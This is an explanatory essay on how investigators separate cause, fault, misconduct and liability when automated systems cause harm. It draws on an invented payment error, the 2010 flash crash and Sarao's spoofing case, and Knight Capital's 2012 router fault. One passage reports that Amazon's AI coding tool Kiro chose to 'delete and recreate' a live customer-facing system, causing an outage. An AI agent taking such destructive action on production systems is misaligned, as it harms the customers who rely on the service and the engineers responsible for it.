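# Separating algorithmic failure from human misconduct in investigations of automated systems

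## What does an investigation have to separate when an automated system causes harm?

When an automated system causes harm, an investigation has to work out what the software contributed, what people contributed, and whether any of those people did wrong. Official bodies have long investigated trading programs, flight-control software and the systems that governments use to calculate welfare debts. They now face incidents involving AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a task through many steps without a person approving each one. Two reports on the same event can disagree without either being wrong, because their writers set out to answer different questions.

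An invented case makes the questions easier to tell apart. An accounting firm pays its clients' bills with a program bought from a software company. A German supplier bills one client for €480,00, using a comma as the decimal point. The program drops the comma and prepares a payment of €48,000. A clerk releases it because there are 300 payments to get through that day and the screen shows only a name, an amount and a green tick. A second check normally holds any payment above €10,000 until someone compares it with the invoice, but a manager had switched that check off a week earlier to clear a backlog. The supplier then goes bankrupt, and the client loses €47,520.

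An investigator could ask four things about this:

- What caused the loss?
- Who fell short of a duty or a standard of care? That is fault, whether or not anyone intended it.
- Who did so knowingly, recklessly or dishonestly, or in breach of a code that bound them? That is misconduct.
- Who must pay, be punished or put things right? That is liability.

The program's misreading, the clerk's click and the manager's decision all helped cause the loss. Fault is less clear. The software company was probably at fault if it sold the program in Europe without ever testing a decimal comma. The clerk had a duty to check amounts, but the firm had supplied no invoice to check them against. The manager's fault depends heavily on facts that the payment log won't contain, such as whether the firm's rules let managers suspend the check. A manager who knew that the rules forbade it committed misconduct. If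 the manager was free to suspend the check and misjudged the risk, that may have been a fault but not misconduct, though it is hard to say where that line falls and what proof is needed. The accounting firm very likely owes the client the money even if nobody there behaved badly.

Legal philosophers have drawn similar distinctions for decades. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: an actor can cause an event, hold a duty that comes with a role, be liable to legal sanction, or be morally responsible. On this account, causing a harm is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility but never enough for either. A negligence claim, for example, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm of a kind that the duty covers. A crime generally requires both the prohibited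 conduct and a state of mind such as intention, recklessness or knowledge.

*What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same senses of responsibility to safety-critical AI, notes that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible even for a harm it did not help cause. The accounting firm, for example, may have to pay for the clerk's mistake simply because it employs the clerk.

People confuse these questions so readily that NHS England, which oversees the English health service, has advised its patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because readers take it to imply blame. Porter and colleagues, who cite the advice, warn that overstating this worry can get in the way of learning from causal analysis. They seem right, since an inquiry that is not allowed to name causes will struggle to recommend anything.

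### "The algorithm did it" and "human error"

The program misread the comma, so "the algorithm did it" is true but incomplete. People chose which number formats the program would accept, picked the invoices for testing it, gave it permission to prepare payments of any size, and set the limit for the second check at €10,000. An account that covers only the program leaves out all of these people, including any who had a duty to choose differently.

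Machine learning weakens the connection between people's choices and what a system does. Engineers can train a model to reach a goal without specifying the steps, so nobody may have chosen the behaviour that did the damage, but people still made choices about testing, permissions and limits. Porter and colleagues therefore accept that an AI system can cause harm but deny that it can bear legal or moral responsibility for it. Their moral argument, that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise, is open to dispute. Their legal argument is stronger because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so an inquiry into liability must go on to examine the people and institutions around it.

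California has enacted a similar rule. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. In the payment case, the software company could no longer argue that its program acted alone, but it could present evidence of the manager's fault.

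The label "human error," by contrast, leaves out the conditions behind the mistake. The clerk released the payment, but another clerk with the same screen and the same 300 payments would probably have released it too. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes a better practice, in which a review of a human mistake covers both the act and the conditions that made it likely.

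The clerk still attracts attention because the click came last. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) describe the same tendency with the example of a light switch. A lamp also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb, but people think of the switch as the cause because it acts last and the effect follows at once.

Accounts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disagree on whether an AI tool or its users caused it. The outage followed engineers' decision to let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, change a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, drawing on a Financial Times report, said the outage lasted 13 hours and attributed it to the tool's choice. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and "not AI". It added that the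 interruption affected one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one of 39 regions, and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have run into the same problem.

That last argument is a good reason to fix the permissions first. But Kiro's action still belongs on the list of causes, because the service would presumably have stayed up if the tool had made a smaller change. The term "user error" also doesn't specify which user. The engineer who ran the tool, whoever configured the access role, and whoever decided that such changes needed no second reviewer may be three people with three different duties. According to The Decoder, AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents.

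The wording of a reporting form can steer an investigation toward one answer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares templates for reporting AI incidents. The European Commission's template includes the early question "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves root causes to the final report. On the OECD's template, reporters state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. They can choose from categories that include overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and can also describe failures in the data or the model. Someone reporting the €48,000 payment on the Commission's form would probably describe how the system handled commas. On the OECD's form, the same person could tick "human error" and add nothing more. Neither entry would reveal that a manager had switched off a check. To discover that, an investigator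 needs what the paper calls organisational context, meaning records of design decisions, safeguards and approvals.

### The but-for test

The simplest test for cause is the but-for test, under which a factor is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 ruling on employment discrimination, the U.S. Supreme Court described the method as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. The court's example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Both mistakes are but-for causes because avoiding either one would have prevented the collision.

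Under this test, the loss from the payment has up to three causes. The client would have lost nothing if the program had read the comma correctly or if the clerk had refused the payment. The manager's decision is also a cause if the second check would have stopped the payment, which investigators would need evidence to show. If the check only sent large payments back to the same clerk with the same screen, this one would probably have gone through anyway, and the manager's decision would not be a cause of the loss, however reckless it was.

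It is tempting to go on and divide the loss up: half to the software, say, and a quarter each to the clerk and the manager. But if any one of the three could have prevented the whole loss, each accounts for 100% of it, and the shares come to 300%. Rothman and Greenland show the same thing with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
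|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12. Without smoking it would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 cases in 12, or 75%. Without drinking it would be 4, so drinking accounts for 8 in 12, or 67%. The two shares total 142% because some cases needed both habits and are counted twice. With more contributing causes, the total can rise without limit. A large share for the software therefore doesn't reduce the people's share, and a company that proves its clerk's click was a but-for cause hasn't shown whether its program was one too.

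Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, goes further and, following the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, calls attempts to divide causation among joint causes meaningless. Her more practical point is that "without this factor" is vague unless someone specifies what would change. Another clerk in the same job would also have released the money, but this clerk might well have caught the error if the screen had shown the invoice. An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat learns much more from the second comparison.

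When courts divide damages into percentages that add up to 100, they are deciding how much each party pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists degrees of fault among the factors in that decision, along with the strength of the causal connection.

The but-for test has two known weaknesses. It can miss causes. If two separate bugs would each have produced the €48,000 figure, removing either one changes nothing, so neither counts as a but-for cause. More formal measures of causal responsibility deal with such cases. The test can also count too many things as causes, including the client's decision to order from Germany, since the loss would not have happened without it. Lawyers narrow the list by also requiring proximate, or legal, cause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as far less crisp. Cozen O'Connor's *Texas Supreme Court Narrows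 Employer Liability and Explains Standard for Proximate Cause* discusses a 2025 road-accident case in which the court accepted that a driver's speed may have been a but-for cause of the injuries. The court still overturned the verdict against the driver and his employer because it considered another vehicle's sudden swerve into oncoming traffic the sole proximate cause.

### Who investigates, and whom

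Three kinds of official inquiry are common in these cases. One is the safety investigation, which aims only to prevent a recurrence, so investigators look for the cause and do not assign blame. In aviation, the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, requires any proceedings over blame or liability to be separate.

A regulator or prosecutor brings an enforcement action to establish whether a particular person or company broke a legal duty, whether they did so knowingly if the law requires proof of that, and what penalty follows.

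A public inquiry, such as a royal commission, has a broad mandate from a government and usually the power to compel evidence. It can examine cause, fault and misconduct together, but it generally leaves punishment and compensation to others.

Three investigations of the €48,000 payment could produce accurate reports that have little in common. Safety investigators would focus on the comma and the clerk's screen, and might never name the manager. A regulator enforcing a rule about second checks would hardly need to mention the comma. A public inquiry, though unlikely for so small a loss, might ask why the firm let a backlog grow until switching off a safeguard looked reasonable. If the safety report doesn't name the manager, that doesn't mean the manager has been cleared of misconduct.

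All these bodies also have to be careful with the word "operator". In aviation rules it commonly means the airline, as in "State of the Operator" in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2001), the international standard on accident investigation. Porter and colleagues also use it for an individual, such as the safety driver in an automated car. Different readers could therefore take "operator error" to mean an error by a company or by one employee.

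Three narrower terms avoid this. The developer is the organisation that designs and builds the system or trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use and sets its permissions. The front-line operator is the person operating or supervising the system when it fails. In the payment case, the developer is the software company, the deployer is the accounting firm, and the front-line operator is the clerk. The manager acted for the deployer.

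The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction between organisations but calls the developer the "provider". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, used the Act's definitions but needed extra rules for awkward cases. One rule is that a company testing its own model before release counts as both the model's provider and its deployer. Amazon also held both roles when its engineers used Kiro on the company's own systems.

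The labels matter because they carry duties. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems under the Act, which include assigning human oversight, monitoring the system in use, keeping its logs and reporting certain incidents. An investigator cannot determine who fell short of those duties without knowing who the deployer was.

Four cases from before the present generation of AI differ in how far the software worked as designed and in what kind of body investigated. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes. The first official account, written by regulators' staff, described a selling program that had followed its instructions, and prosecutors later charged a trader. At Knight Capital, an American broker, a botched software installation in 2012 sent out a flood of unintended orders, and the markets regulator brought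 an enforcement action. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software responded to false sensor data largely as its designers had specified. Safety investigators examined both crashes, and the US Congress and prosecutors pursued the company's conduct. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by the method the government had chosen, which was unlawful. It took a royal commission to establish how officials and ministers had come to adopt and keep that method.

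## Why did official accounts of the 2010 flash crash point first to an algorithm and later to a trader?

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and regained much of the loss within minutes. About $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated. They released preliminary findings on May 18 and a final report on September 30, both listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

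The final staff report put one company's automated selling program near the start of the collapse. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, and the CFTC said that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. The staff had wanted to explain how prices could fall so fast, whereas the lawyers had to prove that Sarao had broken the law, which they could do without settling what caused the crash.

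### The market and the order

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract fixes a price now for settlement later. A fund that owns shares can hedge against a fall by selling futures, because the seller's gain when prices drop offsets part of the loss on the shares. An E-mini is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon.

Buyers and sellers leave their offers in an electronic list called the order book. Other traders can see the ten nearest price levels on each side, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), which opened its civil case against Sarao. A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much, usually because many orders are waiting near the current price. If the buy orders near that price run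 out, the next seller has to accept a lower one.

Much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They will buy from a seller in a hurry, but they hold few contracts at a time and soon resell them, so they can't absorb a very large sale for long.

Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) described sellers already struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The staff didn't name the company, but CNNMoney said press reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas.

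The company used an execution algorithm, a program that cuts a large order into many small ones. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The next 20 minutes went roughly as follows:

- From 2:32 to 2:41, high-frequency traders and others bought what the program sold.
- From 2:41 to 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold off the contracts they had built up, in competition with the program. The E-mini fell 3%.
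- At 2:45 it fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. The staff counted more than 27,000 contracts that high-frequency traders had traded in a 14-second stretch, mostly passing them back and forth. Their net purchases came to only about 200.
- At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
- Trading then resumed slightly higher, and the E-mini rallied more than 40 points in three minutes, as CME Group, the exchange's operator, later recounted.

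The five-second pause was too short for investors to learn anything new about American companies, but long enough for traders to place new orders. This suggests that willing buyers existed but sell orders had been arriving faster than they could respond.

Individual shares had a separate crisis, partly after the E-mini had begun to recover. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* recounts that many trading firms' own safety limits stopped their programs when prices moved too far. With real offers gone, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade. Shares in some companies changed hands for less than a penny and others for $100,000. Without deciding who was at fault, the exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Trades below that threshold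 stood, so an investor who had sold at a 59% discount had to bear the loss.

### How the selling could feed on itself

The 9% target would make the program sell faster in a busy market, where a large sale should do less harm, and slower in a quiet one. This is less cautious than it sounds, because volume counts every trade. A contract that five traders buy in turn adds five to the count, but at most one of them keeps it.

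Suppose 40,000 contracts trade in one minute. The program's sales target for the next minute is then 3,600. If fast traders resell contracts to one another until the volume doubles to 80,000, the target rises to 7,200, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

The size of this effect depends on how often each contract changes hands. If each is traded five times within the minute, 100 contracts from the program add 500 to the volume and 45 to the program's next target. Those 45 add about 20 to the following target, and the effect dies away. At 12 times, the first 100 contracts add 108 to the next target, and the selling grows every minute. The threshold is about 11, because 9% of 11 is roughly one. Real trading is much messier, and fast traders were also reselling contracts from other sellers. Still, the arithmetic shows that the program could make a collapse worse without any bug,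 by following its setting when volume was no longer a good sign of demand.

### Who chose the setting?

The staff wrote that the company chose to sell this way, and did not describe the program as acting on its own. They explained that a customer with a large order must decide how much human judgment to involve. They also noted that the company had made a similarly large sale within the previous year, using manual trading together with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

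The staff identified a human decision as a causal factor but didn't judge whether it was a fault. They didn't establish who picked the setting, whether that person knew the market was short of buyers, or whether anyone at the company or its broker had objected, and a judgment of fault would need those facts. They also didn't find that anyone had broken the law. Hedging is lawful, and no general rule required a seller to spread it over five hours.

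News reports emphasized the program. CNNMoney's account opened with a large investor whose automated software had "sparked" the crash, and WatersTechnology had "Sell Algo" in its headline. The day after the report's release, Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit", which was closer to what the staff had found. One analyst told WatersTechnology that there had been "no market manipulation", but the report hadn't established that, and US authorities later charged a trader with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

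Regulators could act without settling who or what was to blame. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule to pause trading in any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. That November it adopted the market access rule, which makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange.

### The exchange's reply

CME Group (2010) answered the day after the staff report came out. It called the fund company's orders legitimate and ordinary, and made three points about their size and timing:

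- The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling.
- In the three and a half minutes before the market hit bottom, the company accounted for less than 5% of sales.
- More than half of its selling took place while the market was rising.

A small share of volume doesn't show that a program did little damage, because a program that aims for 9% of volume will nearly always have a small share. If volume doubles every minute, 9% of the previous minute's trading is only 4.5% of the current minute's. CME Group's figure of under 5% is therefore what one might expect from such a program during a surge in trading, though it doesn't show that the program caused the surge.

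The staff offered a better measure, investors' net sales and purchases, which left out the fast traders' reselling. They calculated that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while investors adding to theirs bought only about 50,000, leaving a gap of roughly 30,000. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period. If the company had waited and everyone else had behaved the same way, the gap would have closed. Others would not have behaved exactly the same way, but the program was clearly not a trivial part of the selling.

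The point about timing is harder to answer. If the program sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to the bottom and the other 40,000 in about seven minutes afterwards, it sold roughly twice as fast while prices were recovering as it did while they were falling. Waddell & Reed made much the same argument in a May 2010 statement, quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The program's selling therefore can't have been enough to cause a crash by itself. It may still have been a but-for cause, since the same selling can do far more damage when buyers have withdrawn.

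Both companies had an interest in the answer. CME Group makes its money from the futures market, and in April 2015, after the authorities charged Sarao, it repeated its conclusion that this market had not caused the crash (CME Group, 2015). But its figures came from its own trading records, and its figure for the rally is consistent with the staff's numbers.

### The case against Sarao

Investigators considered human wrongdoing from the start. The preliminary report in May 2010 found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a "fat finger" typing error, according to Compliance Week. Almost five years later, the authorities brought a case against a trader who had been deceiving the market on the day of the crash.

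Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. Sarao traded E-minis from London using a modified version of ordinary trading software. One of its functions, which the CFTC called the "layering algorithm", let him place four to six very large sell orders with a click of the mouse, usually three or more price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders whenever the market moved, so that other traders could see them but were very unlikely to trade against them. The orders made it look as if heavy selling was on the way, and some of the people and programs monitoring the order book would sell. Sarao could then buy at the lower price. When he switched the program off, the price typically recovered.

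The trader's emails showed that the program was working as he intended. In the CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the court recorded that in early 2009 he told a programmer he wanted to "spoof" the market down. He later complained that other traders were accepting his fake orders and that this was costing him money, whereas an honest seller would want buyers to accept the orders. The emails left almost no room for an innocent explanation of the cancellations, which trading records alone might have allowed.

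On the day of the crash he ran the layering program for more than four hours in total. From 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. he left it on without a break, which was unusually long for him. By the end of that stretch, his orders to sell 3,600 contracts nearly equalled all the waiting orders to buy. The table sets this beside the fund company's sale:

| New York time | Sarao's layering program | The fund's selling program | E-mini price |
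|---|---|---|---|
| 12:17–2:32 | On | Off | Falling |
| 2:32–2:40 | On | On | Falling |
| 2:41–2:44 | Off | On | Down 3% |
| 2:45 (15 seconds) | Off | On | Down 1.7% |
| After the pause | Off | On | Rising |

Sarao switched off the program just before the steepest fall. According to the CFTC, the price usually rebounded when he did that, but this time it plunged. This suggests that his layered orders weren't directly pushing the price down during the crash. They could still have had a delayed effect, because two hours of false selling pressure might have driven away buyers who would have helped support the price at 2:41. Sarao also placed 135 large sell orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45 and cancelled 132 of them without a trade. Some of these manual orders may have come during the crash.

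In announcing the case, the CFTC (2015) said only that the trader's conduct had contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which had contributed to market conditions that led to the crash. Each link in that chain could be true even if the crash would have happened without him. He used the program on at least 442 trading days, and the Flash Crash happened on only one of them. His orders therefore weren't enough to cause a crash on their own, but, like the fund's sale, they could have mattered more in an already fragile market.

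### What he admitted and what the courts decided

Prosecutors obtained a 22-count indictment against Sarao in September 2015. After his extradition, he pleaded guilty on November 9, 2016, to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the case summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The fraud count covered a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014, including the day of the crash, May 6, 2010. The spoofing count covered only orders on March 10, 2014. This is likely one reason: the specific federal ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011, although fraud and price manipulation were already illegal in 2010.

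In the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), prosecutors described the trader's orders on May 6 but didn't mention the crash. They didn't need to, because he could be guilty of spoofing even if his orders had no effect on the market. It was enough that he intended to cancel them when he placed them. Prosecutors based the fraud charge on a scheme to deceive other traders.

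In the consent order that settled the civil case, Sarao admitted all of the CFTC's allegations, and the court entered a finding that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book on the day of the crash. The order linked this imbalance to the crash by relying on the regulators' preliminary findings from May 2010, which didn't mention him. Because the two sides agreed on the wording and there was no trial, no expert had to defend the causal claim under questioning. Sarao also agreed not to deny the allegations in public. His admission is strong evidence of what he meant to do, but he knew little more than anyone else about why thousands of other traders acted as they did.

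The court ordered the trader to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a penalty of exactly twice that amount. Both figures follow from his gains and don't depend on how much of the crash he caused.

In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail. The original charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Prosecutors had recommended no further jail, citing his "extraordinary cooperation", his autism diagnosis and the loss of most of his trading profits to fraudsters, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader*. The light sentence therefore does not show that the court thought his role in the crash was small.

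### What later researchers found

Researchers have tested parts of both official accounts. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun used the exchange's records of every completed E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour. Sixteen belonged to high-frequency traders, and others to "fundamental" buyers and sellers, who ended the day with a substantially larger or smaller position than they started with. The researchers then compared how each group behaved before and during the crash.

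The researchers' slides, titled *The Flash Crash*, reported that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded much as they had on the previous three days. This went against popular opinion. In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers had named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor to that day's volatility. An early version of the paper added that high-frequency traders appeared to have made the fall worse by selling in competition with the fundamental sellers. Both findings can be true, because a trader who always sells quickly does little harm on a normal day but can deepen a collapse.

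This work supports the staff's explanation, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because Kirilenko worked at the CFTC and the staff drew on the same kind of records. An investigator who looked only at completed trades would see Sarao's genuine buying and selling but almost none of his spoofing. His layered orders that day led to trades in only 81 contracts, although he changed the orders more than 81,000 times.

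Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin addressed that gap in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, using detailed records of the order book as well as trades. They concluded that Sarao's spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the crash was not a foreseeable result of it. The second conclusion matters separately because the law often limits responsibility to harms that a person could have foreseen. Their data fitted the staff's explanation of a large and badly executed sale in a weak market. They also built a simulation in which such a sale could produce a flash crash without spoofing. This shows that the crash can be explained without Sarao, though it can't prove that May 6 would have gone the same way without him.

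*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, puts more weight on the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades on share exchanges, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This lets buyers in one market make up for a shortage in the other. Menkveld and Yueshen examined trading in both at very short intervals and found that this link had broken down around the time of the crash. On their account, the large seller was selling into a market cut off from buyers elsewhere. That would explain how a sale the market might normally have absorbed did so much damage, and why selling could continue during the recovery. The large sale could still have been a trigger under this explanation, but Sarao has no special role in it.

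In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023), Kyle and Anna Obizhaeva used a general model of how trading moves prices to estimate the effect of sales of various sizes. For the sale on May 6, the model predicted a fall of less than 1%, but the E-mini fell about 5%. They suggest that unusually fast selling made up much of the difference, which would also fit the quick rebound. If they are right, the decision to sell 75,000 contracts mattered less than the decision to sell them in 20 minutes. The company knew it could sell more slowly, because it had spread an earlier sale over five hours.

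## Why was Knight Capital's software fault treated as a failure of management?

On August 1, 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, New Jersey, flooded US stock exchanges with unintended orders for 45 minutes. A loss of more than $460 million left the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The orders came from a software fault that became active because a technician had missed one of eight servers during an update. The SEC still based its case on the firm's lack of safeguards, because the rule it was enforcing required brokers to have controls that would catch bad orders, whatever their cause.

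### How the fault worked

The SEC described the fault in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight sent many of its orders to the exchanges through a router called SMARS, which split each "parent" order, such as a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders based on how many shares were available in each market. To stop at 1,000, the software had to count the shares it had already bought.

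The fault developed over nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function in the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers, where it could still run.
- In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted filled shares to an earlier point in the router's sequence. This disabled the count for Power Peg. Nobody retested the old function, so nobody found out that it would no longer stop when an order was complete.
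- In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg so that "yes" would start the new function instead.
- From July 27 Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to the eighth server, where "yes" still meant Power Peg.

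This did no damage until the exchange's program opened on August 1 and orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, Power Peg kept sending child orders after each order had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code, but they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per customer order, made at a rate of about 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, which means it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

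Knight probably lost money because its own orders pushed prices up where it was buying and down where it was selling, and it then had to reverse the trades at a loss. A general rise or fall in share prices can't explain the loss, because gains and losses on the stocks it had bought and sold would have nearly cancelled out. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have.

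### What people could have done that morning

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about orders Knight had received for early trading. By 9:30 it had sent 97 emails, which referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled".

The missed server had also caused these emails, so following them up could have led staff to it. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. Someone who did open one might have been reassured by the word "disabled". The SEC said only that the emails gave Knight a "potential opportunity" to find the problem. It's hard to say whether any recipient was at fault without knowing how many such emails arrived on an ordinary day.

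When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades had come from because the account took in trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen sounded no alarm and didn't show the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

The limit was $2 million, and if the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed it in about a second. Nobody watching a screen could have enforced the limit, and Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders automatically.

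Knight also had no procedures to guide staff in an emergency like this one. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which let orders start Power Peg on those servers as well. Undoing the latest change is a natural first response, and it would have helped if the new code had been faulty. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading before anyone understood the fault, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to do that.

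### A duty to have safeguards

The SEC brought the case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule adopted six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers with access to the exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset capital limit. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

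Knight broke the rule by not having adequate controls. The SEC said the breach had begun by July 14, 2011, more than a year before the loss. Knight would therefore have been in breach even if the technician had updated all eight servers. The SEC didn't have to prove that the inadequate controls caused the loss, or that anyone at Knight had intended or foreseen it. In the case against Sarao, by contrast, the authorities had to show intent.

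The SEC found failures in most parts of Knight's system of controls:

- Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the 212 customer orders were valid and there was nothing for those checks to catch. It had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An existing limit on prices didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these had.
- It had no capital limit for the whole firm that would automatically block further orders.
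- It had no written procedures for installing code on the router, and didn't require a second technician to review the work.
- It had no procedures for responding to a serious technical incident.
- Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.
- Its written description of the controls was incomplete, and its chief executive's certificate didn't state that the controls complied with the rule.

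Some of these measures would probably have prevented or reduced the loss, but better paperwork might have changed nothing that morning. The SEC wrote only that a second check of the installation "could have" revealed the missed server, and it left a formal analysis of the causes to others.

The best evidence of a management failure is an earlier accident, which gave managers a warning ten months before the larger loss. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk used test data over a weekend, then mistakenly kept using it when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In the SEC's announcement of the settlement (2013), its enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component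 malfunctions".

Knight used safeguards elsewhere in the firm that it hadn't applied to its router, a program that handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Other groups had written procedures for installing code, and one group's trading strategies shut down automatically when their losses or gains passed a limit. One could object that any missing safeguard looks unreasonable after a disaster. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the regulator had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to work out for themselves what was reasonable. The objection has some force for the unread emails and for the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005, years before the rule existed, but it is much weaker for the router's controls.

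The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules on short selling. The router had sold shares that Knight hadn't arranged to borrow, and had labelled the sales incorrectly. The firm was liable for those sales even though nobody had decided to make them.

### The penalty and the people

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost, and accepted a censure. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. The firm had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives, and couldn't dismiss the consultant without approval from SEC staff. These terms gave the enforcement action some of the preventive role of a safety investigation. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, which were never tested at trial because it settled.

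The SEC charged only the firm, and its order names no employees. The order states that Knight broke the rules "willfully". A footnote explains that in securities law this means only that a person "knows what he is doing", and that the person need not know that the act breaks a rule. The finding is therefore not evidence that anyone at Knight knowingly broke the law.

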